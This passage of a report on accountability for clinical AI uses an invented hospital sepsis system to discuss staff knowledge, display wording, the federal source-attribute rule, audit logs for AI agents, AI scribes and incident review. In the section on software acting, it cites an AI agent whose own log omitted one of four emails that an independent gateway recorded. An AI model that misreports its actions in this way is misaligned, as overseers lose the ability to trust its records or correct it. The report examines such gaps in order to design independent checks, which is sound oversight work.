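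Most figures on nurses' AI training come from businesses. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 46% of 2,240 US nurses surveyed by Incredible Health, a nurse-recruitment vendor for hospitals, had no training in using AI at work. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, from the commercial site Nurse.org, reports that 60% of nurses exposed to AI had inadequate training, but doesn't give the number of respondents.

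*Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, from the consultancy McKinsey, is more optimistic. In its surveys, the share of US nurses who named lack of knowledge among their top three concerns fell from 36% in 2024 to 22% in 2026. But the surveys measured concern, and nurses who wrongly believe they understand a system won't be concerned about their lack of knowledge.

Clinicians also disagree about who is responsible for an AI error, according to *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' views. Participants in a study in Oman favored sharing liability between physicians and manufacturers, while respondents to an international survey put the main responsibility on physicians. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that let people name more than one party, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible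 for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution.

Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted that responsibility stays with them, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work. Uygun İlikhan and colleagues write that physicians tended to blame developers, while other staff tended to blame clinicians, but their published questionnaire has no question about this, so the finding is hard to rely on.

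These opinions are about responsibility in general, so a nurse could hold any of them and still not know that she is responsible for responding to the alert on her screen.

### Labels, displays and fact sheets

A label such as "AI-generated" identifies the source of advice but may not help a clinician judge it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that human experts had written but that was labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert. Radiologists thought less of the advice when it was labeled as AI, but wrong advice made physicians less accurate under either label. A label also loses its value once it appears on most of the record. A note about what to check, such as "typed notes not searched", is more useful.

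The difference between "recommended" and "done" needs a stronger signal than one changed word, because people can miss small differences on a display. In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. A likely explanation is that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The same knob controlled both, and the display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate. Airbus later changed the display to make the two look different.

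On a hospital screen, "lactate ordered" and "antibiotic order drafted" can look just as similar if they appear in one list in the same type. The hospital could put completed actions and waiting drafts in separate boxes, with the status written in words as well as shown by color, since some staff can't tell the colors apart. We can't tell from one plane crash how many errors this would prevent on a ward, but the hospital could easily test it by showing ten nurses the screen for five seconds and asking them what has already happened.

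A fact sheet can hold more than an alert. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak et al., 2020) proposes a one-page sheet, designed for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital, with sections on uses, directions and warnings like those in a medicine leaflet. The paper doesn't test whether clinicians who read the sheet make better decisions. A nurse is unlikely to read a full page during an emergency, so the hospital should put the one or two most important warnings on the alert itself.

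### The federal rule on source attributes

Since the beginning of 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record software to give users "source attributes", a standard set of facts about how each predictive tool works and how its developer built, tested and maintains it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 attributes and describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health record software.

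The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists some of the attributes, including the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic data. Users must be able to read these attributes in plain language, but the developer may put them behind a click or a link.

AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, from November 2024, notes that the rule binds developers of certified record software but not AI developers in general. If the invented hospital bought its sepsis system from a separate company and connected it to the records itself, the rule might not apply. The attributes also describe the product, so they wouldn't include the hospital's own threshold or the person who answers alerts at night.

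The requirement is about to end. ONC, the federal health IT office, published the HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28, 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes every source attribute requirement, along with developers' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, with some provisions following on January 1, 2027.

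ONC originally wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Many commenters objected, and it removed only 14, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. It still went ahead with the cut to source attributes.

When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory approach to AI, as the law firm Reed Smith reported. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The complaint about utility is fair at the bedside, because a page behind a link won't help a nurse who doesn't know it exists. But the attributes can also help the sepsis lead write exclusions, and they can help a hospital find out which tools use race, sex or age, as Section 1557 still requires. Less than two years was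 also a short time to demonstrate any benefit.

Customer contracts, FDA requirements or nondiscrimination law may still require developers to provide some of this information, according to National Law Review. A hospital that wants to keep the source attributes should therefore ask for them in its next contract, starting with intended use and out-of-scope use.

### Training, drills and handover

Several organizations recommend training but say little about what it should achieve. The Joint Commission, in voluntary guidance summarized by Palmieri and colleagues, asks for role-specific training and documentation on each tool. The AMA's delegates adopted a policy in 2026 that "highly recommended" training before clinicians use AI in the medical record, Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The EU's AI Act will require training for people who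 oversee high-risk systems.

Role-specific training for the sepsis system could be short. A physician needs to know that the draft fluid order may miss heart failure recorded in a typed note. A charge nurse needs to know which alerts come to her and when. A laboratory technician needs to know who receives the result of a test that no clinician ordered. The hospital can fit much of this into existing routines, and 49% of physicians in the AMA's survey wanted AI training included in their training on the record system.

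Training alone is unlikely to be enough, as the Pakistani trial suggested. Trained nurses in Carter's survey used AI more than untrained nurses who had no interest in training, but the survey didn't measure whether they used it safely.

Drills at least let trainers see what clinicians do. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook et al., 2011) combined 609 studies and found that simulation greatly improved knowledge and skills and moderately improved results for patients. Those studies compared simulation with no training, so they don't show that it works better than a good lecture, and they predate today's clinical AI. A ten-minute drill on the ward could still be worthwhile. The trainer would show a nurse an automatic order and an unsigned draft for a patient who is getting worse, and watch whether the nurse calls a physician.

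Shift handover has better evidence. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after resident physicians adopted a standard handover format. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. The program also included training and observation, so the format may not explain the whole reduction, and the study involved neither nurses nor AI. But it supports giving the status of automatic actions a fixed place in the handover, since a tired nurse at the end of a shift might otherwise leave it out.

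### When a blood test looks like a physician's order

Suppose a temporary nurse starts her first shift at the invented hospital at 11 p.m. At 10:40, the laboratory reported a high lactate level for one of her patients. The system then drafted the treatment orders and, under its standing protocol, ordered a repeat test for 1:40 a.m. The patient's screen shows "Sepsis protocol active. Repeat lactate ordered." The departing nurse reads this out at handover.

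At the hospital where the temporary nurse usually works, only physicians order that test, so she concludes that a physician knows about the patient and is deciding on treatment. But the on-duty physician is busy with someone else and hasn't opened the draft. At 11:10 the draft has been waiting for 30 minutes, and as the patient's nurse she is supposed to call the physician, but she sees no need to. She takes the blood at 1:40. At 4 a.m., more than five hours after the first result, the physician finds a second, higher result and an unsigned antibiotic order.

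The software did everything that the register allows it to do. The nurse can be asked why she didn't call, but the hospital has more to explain, because it put a newcomer in front of a screen that left out who had ordered the test. This wording would have prevented the misunderstanding:

> The sepsis system ordered a repeat lactate for 1:40 a.m. No physician has acknowledged the first result. The antibiotic and fluid have **not been started** because they need a physician's signature. If nobody has signed by 11:10 p.m., the patient's nurse should call the on-duty physician on 4410. Selecting Cancel cancels the blood test.

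The departing nurse could then hand over the patient in a few seconds:

> "For bed 12, the computer ordered the 1:40 lactate, and no doctor has looked at the first one yet. The antibiotic isn't signed. If it's still unsigned at 11:10, you call 4410."

The screen has to change as soon as a physician acknowledges the result. If it still reads "no physician" after one has come and gone, nurses will learn to ignore it. "Acknowledged" is also a safer word than "told", because the software can record a physician pressing a button but not a conversation in the corridor.

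The hospital should also have the system page the physician whenever it orders the repeat test. The nurse's assumption would then usually be harmless. Changing the software once is also more reliable than correcting every new nurse's assumptions. The wording would still matter on nights when the physician doesn't answer the page.

### Checking what staff know

The simplest way to find out whether staff know these boundaries is to ask them on the ward. Every few months, someone from outside the ward could visit at different hours, including a weekend night, show each clinician a sample screen and compare the answers with the register. The results for 20 nurses might look like this:

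| Question | Correct answers | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer this alert if you can't? | 9 of 20 | The specialist sepsis nurse, who has gone home |
| Has a physician seen this lactate order? | 12 of 20 | Yes |
| Is this antibiotic order active? | 18 of 20 | Yes |
| How do you cancel the blood test? | 14 of 20 | Ask a physician to do it |

These numbers are invented, but they show why an average score would be misleading. The six nurses who can't cancel the test might subject a patient to an unnecessary blood draw. The two who wrongly think the antibiotic order is active could leave a patient with sepsis untreated, so the hospital should fix that part of the screen first.

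Asking 20 nurses is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to compare wards. If 12 of the 20 answer correctly, the share among all the nurses could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. The sample should include temporary staff, who are the most likely to have missed the training. The visitor shouldn't record names, because nurses who expect a score will memorize the answers or avoid the visitor.

Sometimes the register itself needs correcting. If most nurses on a ward name the senior resident as the person who responds to unanswered alerts, that may be because the resident is the one who comes. The sepsis lead should then find out whether that arrangement works better than the official one.

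A nurse may also answer every question correctly in a quiet moment and still not phone the physician when she has six patients. The hospital should compare the answers with what happens on real shifts, for example by counting how often someone phoned the physician once a draft had waited 30 minutes.

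## Recording a single decision and reconstructing it after harm

A hospital can learn what its staff usually know by questioning 20 nurses. After an injury, it has to find out, often months later, what one nurse and one physician knew on a particular afternoon that neither remembers well. Its two main records are the audit log and the clinician's note in the chart. The audit log automatically records what the AI system received, produced and did, and when. The note describes the patient's condition, the treatment and the reasoning behind it.

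### Two records of one decision

The log can show that a physician rejected a draft order at 2:16 p.m., but not that she had examined the patient's wound and found it clean. Her note can explain that, but no physician will write down a model's version number. The hospital therefore needs both:

| What a reviewer needs | In the audit log | In the clinician's note |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, threshold and order template in use | Nothing |
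| Inputs | Each measurement used, and when staff took it | Relevant facts that the software didn't have |
| Output | The score, or the full text of the draft | The recommendation in a few words |
| Time shown | When it reached a screen and when someone opened it | When the clinician assessed the patient |
| Who saw it | The account and role | Who decided, and whom they consulted |
| Action taken | Accepted, edited, rejected or left unanswered | What the patient received |
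| Reason | Any reason selected from a menu | Why the clinician accepted or overrode the advice |

Electronic health records log who opened a chart, but those logs don't capture the use of AI models. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found no broadly adopted standard for recording that use. They propose a protocol called MedLog, which creates a record each time a model runs. The first entry is made before the model produces any output, so a run that crashes is still recorded. The system can add the patient's outcome later.

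The log also has to include scores that produced no alert. Otherwise it will contain nothing about a patient whose score peaked just under the threshold, and nobody can investigate why there was no alert.

A reviewer also needs to know how old each measurement was. In Bern, Switzerland, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A reviewer who saw only the low score might conclude that the patient had looked well, when nobody had tested her lactate in the past 22 hours.

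The Bern pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, so hospitals will want to store less. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, and keeping detailed traces only for a sample of cases or for risky ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly suggests full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Choosing what to keep by risk suits orders better than risk scores, because in a silent miss the score is wrongly low, and the hospital would keep only a summary of the case.

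In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah recommends keeping clinician-reviewed content in the medical record and storing system logs in a separate repository. Flynn warns that keeping too much creates legal risk in lawsuits. A short chart helps the next clinician, but both lawyers advise health care organizations, and their recommendations may reflect those clients' interests. A hospital that deletes its logs also loses evidence that could clear its staff.

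### When the software acts

An ordinary log can misidentify who placed an order. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it. The automatic lactate test could therefore appear under the name of the on-duty physician, who may know nothing about it. To prevent this, the paper proposes a credential that names both the agent and the person who delegated authority to it.

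For any order that software places by itself, the log should show:

- the software's identity and version, separate from any person's account;
- the person whose authority it used, which for the lactate test is the sepsis lead;
- the protocol that allowed the step, and the facts that met its conditions;
- the information that the software actually read;
- when it placed the order, whom it notified, and the last moment at which someone could have canceled.

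*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording what an agent retrieved, rather than everything it could have looked up. If an agent had access to a typed note about heart failure but never opened it, someone reading a log of only its access rights might wrongly conclude that the agent had considered the note.

How long staff have to cancel an AI agent's action affects who must answer for the result. If the agent orders a repeat lactate test, nurses and physicians have about three hours to cancel it before the blood draw, though that time is little use if the system did not notify them of the order. If the agent changed an infusion pump's rate within two seconds, nobody on the ward could have prevented it, and the person who approved the protocol would have to answer.

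An agent that writes its own log can leave things out. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the agent's log listed three emails, while an independent gateway that handled its messages had recorded four. The same paper warns that a confirmation recorded by the agent's own interface proves only that someone's account registered a click. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) would add a cryptographic signature to each entry so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, but the signature wouldn't show whether the entry was true in the first place. Hospitals already have a partial solution, because their laboratory and pharmacy systems keep separate records that a reviewer can compare with the agent's.

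### One afternoon, entry by entry

Suppose a 71-year-old woman in the invented hospital develops a fever the day after a hip operation. The table shows which entry establishes who was responsible for deciding her treatment at each point.

| Time | What happened | Entry that settles it | Who held the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:02 p.m. | Her score reaches 0.34 and an alert appears | Log: alert delivered to her nurse | The nurse, for the response |
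| 2:07 | The nurse calls the physician | Nurse's note: time and name | The physician |
| 2:16 | The physician examines her, rejects the draft antibiotic and fluid, and orders a lactate test | Log: rejection; physician's note: reason | The physician |
| 2:50 | The lactate is high; the system orders a repeat for 5:50 and pages the physician | Log: fixed rule 2, approved by the sepsis lead | The physician for treatment, the sepsis lead for the repeat test |
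| 2:58 | The physician opens the result and orders nothing | Log: result opened from her account | The physician, with new information |
| 6:10 | The second lactate is much higher | Log: result sent to the physician | The physician |
| 6:20 | The physician signs for the antibiotic | Log: signed order | The physician |
| 7:30 | The patient goes to intensive care with septic shock and kidney damage | Chart | The intensive care team |

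At 2:16 the physician wrote: "Fever and fast pulse one day after surgery, in pain. Wound clean, blood pressure normal. Sepsis unlikely. No antibiotic for now; will reconsider if lactate is high." This is a defensible reason for rejecting the draft, even though the software turned out to be right. Her decision at 2:58 is harder to defend, because the lactate was high and the patient waited more than three hours longer for an antibiotic.

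Without the 2:58 entry, the hospital could not tell from its records which of two things happened. The physician might have read the result and decided to wait for the repeat, in which case she would have to explain her judgment. Or the page might have gone to a phone that nobody was carrying, and she might have first heard about the lactate at 6:10, in which case the hospital would have to explain its paging system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes the same problem formally: if two histories leave identical records, no reviewer can tell from those records which one happened.

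Even the complete log doesn't prove that she read the result. It records that the result was "opened from her account", but a colleague might have opened it on a computer where she was still logged in. The log also can't show whether an antibiotic at 3 p.m. would have saved the patient's kidneys.

### How much clinicians should write

Either side in a lawsuit could use the physician's note at 2:16. It shows that she examined the patient and made her own decision, but it also records a promise to reconsider, which she apparently didn't do. Without the note, a lawyer could suggest that she had dismissed the alert without thinking, and there would be nothing in the log to refute this.

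Writing a note about every AI recommendation would take too long. If a physician receives 40 recommendations a shift and spends one minute explaining her response to each, that takes 40 minutes. If she explains only the 15% that she rejects, it takes six minutes.

In its 2024 guidance, the FSMB comes close to that second approach by asking physicians to document why they rejected an AI's advice. Castro (2026), in *AI in clinical documentation*, goes further, proposing that no AI recommendation should carry authority until a clinician has explicitly attested to it. He also argues that clicking "sign" is different from owning the reasoning, which is a good argument against his own proposal if clinicians come to attest with a routine click.

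Requiring a reason for every override can produce records with little useful information. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle et al., 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' medical centers. Prescribers had to enter a reason for overriding the most serious warnings, but 53% of the entries amounted to no reason, and only 20% were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders. Those were drug alerts from 2003 and 2004, but a mandatory box on a sepsis alert would probably produce similar answers.

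Clinicians should explain a decision in writing only when it would otherwise puzzle a reader. Examples include rejecting the software's advice about urgent treatment and following advice that departs from usual care. The note should contain any relevant information the software couldn't access and what would change the clinician's mind. Two sentences are usually enough. If the clinician adds something after the patient deteriorates, she should mark it as a late entry, because the log will show when she wrote it.

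### Notes that the clinician didn't write

A chart note is good evidence of a clinician's reasoning only if it records her own reasoning, and AI note-writing tools weaken that evidence. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a visit for which the AI wrote "Continue tacrolimus" although she and the patient had decided to stop the drug, which suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects.

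Tests in Ontario suggest that such mistakes are common before review. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the results for 20 note-writing products the province had approved. Each vendor had produced notes from the same two simulated consultations. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine invented information, such as a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note. Every product made at least one of these kinds of mistake, though two recordings are too few to give an error rate for everyday use.

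Physicians can correct these drafts. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, says physicians should review, edit and sign each note. *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare*, from the law firm Thompson Coburn, says providers remain accountable for the accuracy of the record. Ontario's guidelines called for manual review, but physicians didn't have to confirm in the software that they had done it. The auditor recommended requiring this confirmation, and the province's purchasing agency agreed to look at whether that was feasible.

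Evidence from Kenya shows why a signature may not be enough. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarizes a study of 1,469 patient visits at 16 primary care clinics where clinicians used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. Because the model was giving advice, this isn't an error rate for note-writing tools. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm attributed to the model.

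A reviewer can learn more from the hospital's log than from an attestation if the log keeps the AI's draft beside the signed version. The reviewer can then see what the physician changed, and whether she signed a 900-word note eight seconds after opening it. The physician should type or dictate the explanation for any override herself, because a sentence like "sepsis considered and felt unlikely" is poor evidence that she considered sepsis if the AI wrote it.

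A recording of the visit could settle what Yazdany and her patient had agreed, but it may no longer exist. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most or perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because of malpractice concerns. The claim rests on conversations among colleagues, since hospitals rarely publish their policies. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a case in which a clinic refused to give a patient a visit recording. The court agreed with the AMA and two Washington state associations, which argued that recordings are temporary administrative tools and that only the final note reflects the physician's judgment.

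That argument is much weaker when the dispute is about whether the final note is accurate. Recordings also raise serious privacy concerns, so keeping them forever would be a poor solution. A hospital could keep each one for a few weeks after the patient gets access to the note, so that she has time to notice errors, such as a listed drug she has stopped taking.

### After an incident

Once the patient is safe, the hospital should preserve the evidence by suspending automatic deletion and saving the log, the drafts, the duty roster and the exact versions of the model and order template. If IT staff install an update the next morning without saving the old version, nobody can rerun that version on the patient's data.

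The internal review should also cover other patients. Suppose the hospital finds 40 cases in three months where a physician rejected the draft orders and the lactate then came back high. If nobody responded within an hour in 14 of them, the problem involves more than one physician. The hospital could then have the system reopen a rejected draft whenever a high lactate arrives. Before switching this on, the sepsis lead should check how many extra interruptions it would cause. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also recommend revalidating a system after correcting it, and restoring an earlier version or withdrawing it if necessary.

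The developer should receive the version, the inputs and the output, since other hospitals may have the same fault. If the function counts as a medical device, US hospitals must report any death it may have caused or contributed to within ten working days, to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that user error can also make an event reportable. In the example, a failed page might be a device problem and a physician's considered decision to wait probably isn't, so the missing 2:58 entry could leave the hospital unsure whether it had to file a report.

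Hospitals can also report to a patient safety organization, which collects incidents from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Federal law keeps most of these reports out of lawsuits, though it doesn't protect the original chart. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend adding AI incidents to existing safety reporting systems, according to Palmieri and colleagues. Using the existing system is better than creating a separate AI form, because a nurse may not know that AI was involved. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Economou of Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, warns that ways to report and learn from AI-related safety problems haven't kept up with AI's use.

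The patient should hear about the incident before the review is complete. Agyei includes patient communication and redress in a proposed framework for clinical AI, alongside the investigation itself. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise telling patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and Palmieri and colleagues reasonably ask what "appropriate" means for routine uses. After an injury like this one, it is much clearer. A physician could tell the patient:

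> "At two o'clock the computer warned that you might have sepsis. Your doctor examined you, thought sepsis was unlikely and ordered a blood test. The result was high, but you didn't get an antibiotic until 6:20. We don't yet know why, and we'll tell you what we find."

She should also learn how often such warnings are wrong, because otherwise the physician's first decision will look worse than it was.

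This kind of honesty doesn't necessarily lead to more lawsuits, though hospitals may worry that it will. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims at the University of Michigan's health system fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after it began disclosing errors and offering compensation. The study didn't concern AI, and it had no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

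### What incident databases can show

Pennsylvania has one of the largest collections of safety reports, with 326,672 from hospitals and other facilities in 2025, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026). In an earlier analysis, the Patient Safety Authority (2025) found very few reports in this database that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. The Authority cautioned that the true number could be higher because staff may not mention AI or know that they are using it.

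Reports about devices known to contain AI are often no clearer. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 of them. The problem was potentially related to AI in 108 reports (25.2%), but another 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell.

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, possibly because their manufacturers were unusually diligent about reporting. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and neither account linked the death to the device. The FDA's categories of malfunction, injury and death fit AI poorly, because a model that works badly for one group of patients may not have malfunctioned in the usual sense.

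Low numbers in these databases are therefore weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023, but nobody knows how many events went unreported. When a device misses a problem, the failure is especially likely to go unreported because staff have no alert to complain about. A few such failures are reported, and Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes an FDA report alleging that a heart monitor overlooked abnormal heartbeats.

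A hospital can improve its incident reports without asking staff to recognize when AI was involved. The incident form could use the audit log to automatically list every AI function that ran on the patient in the previous 24 hours. A nurse who has never heard of the hospital's sepsis model would still file a report that mentions it, and an investigator could later work out whether the model had contributed to the harm.
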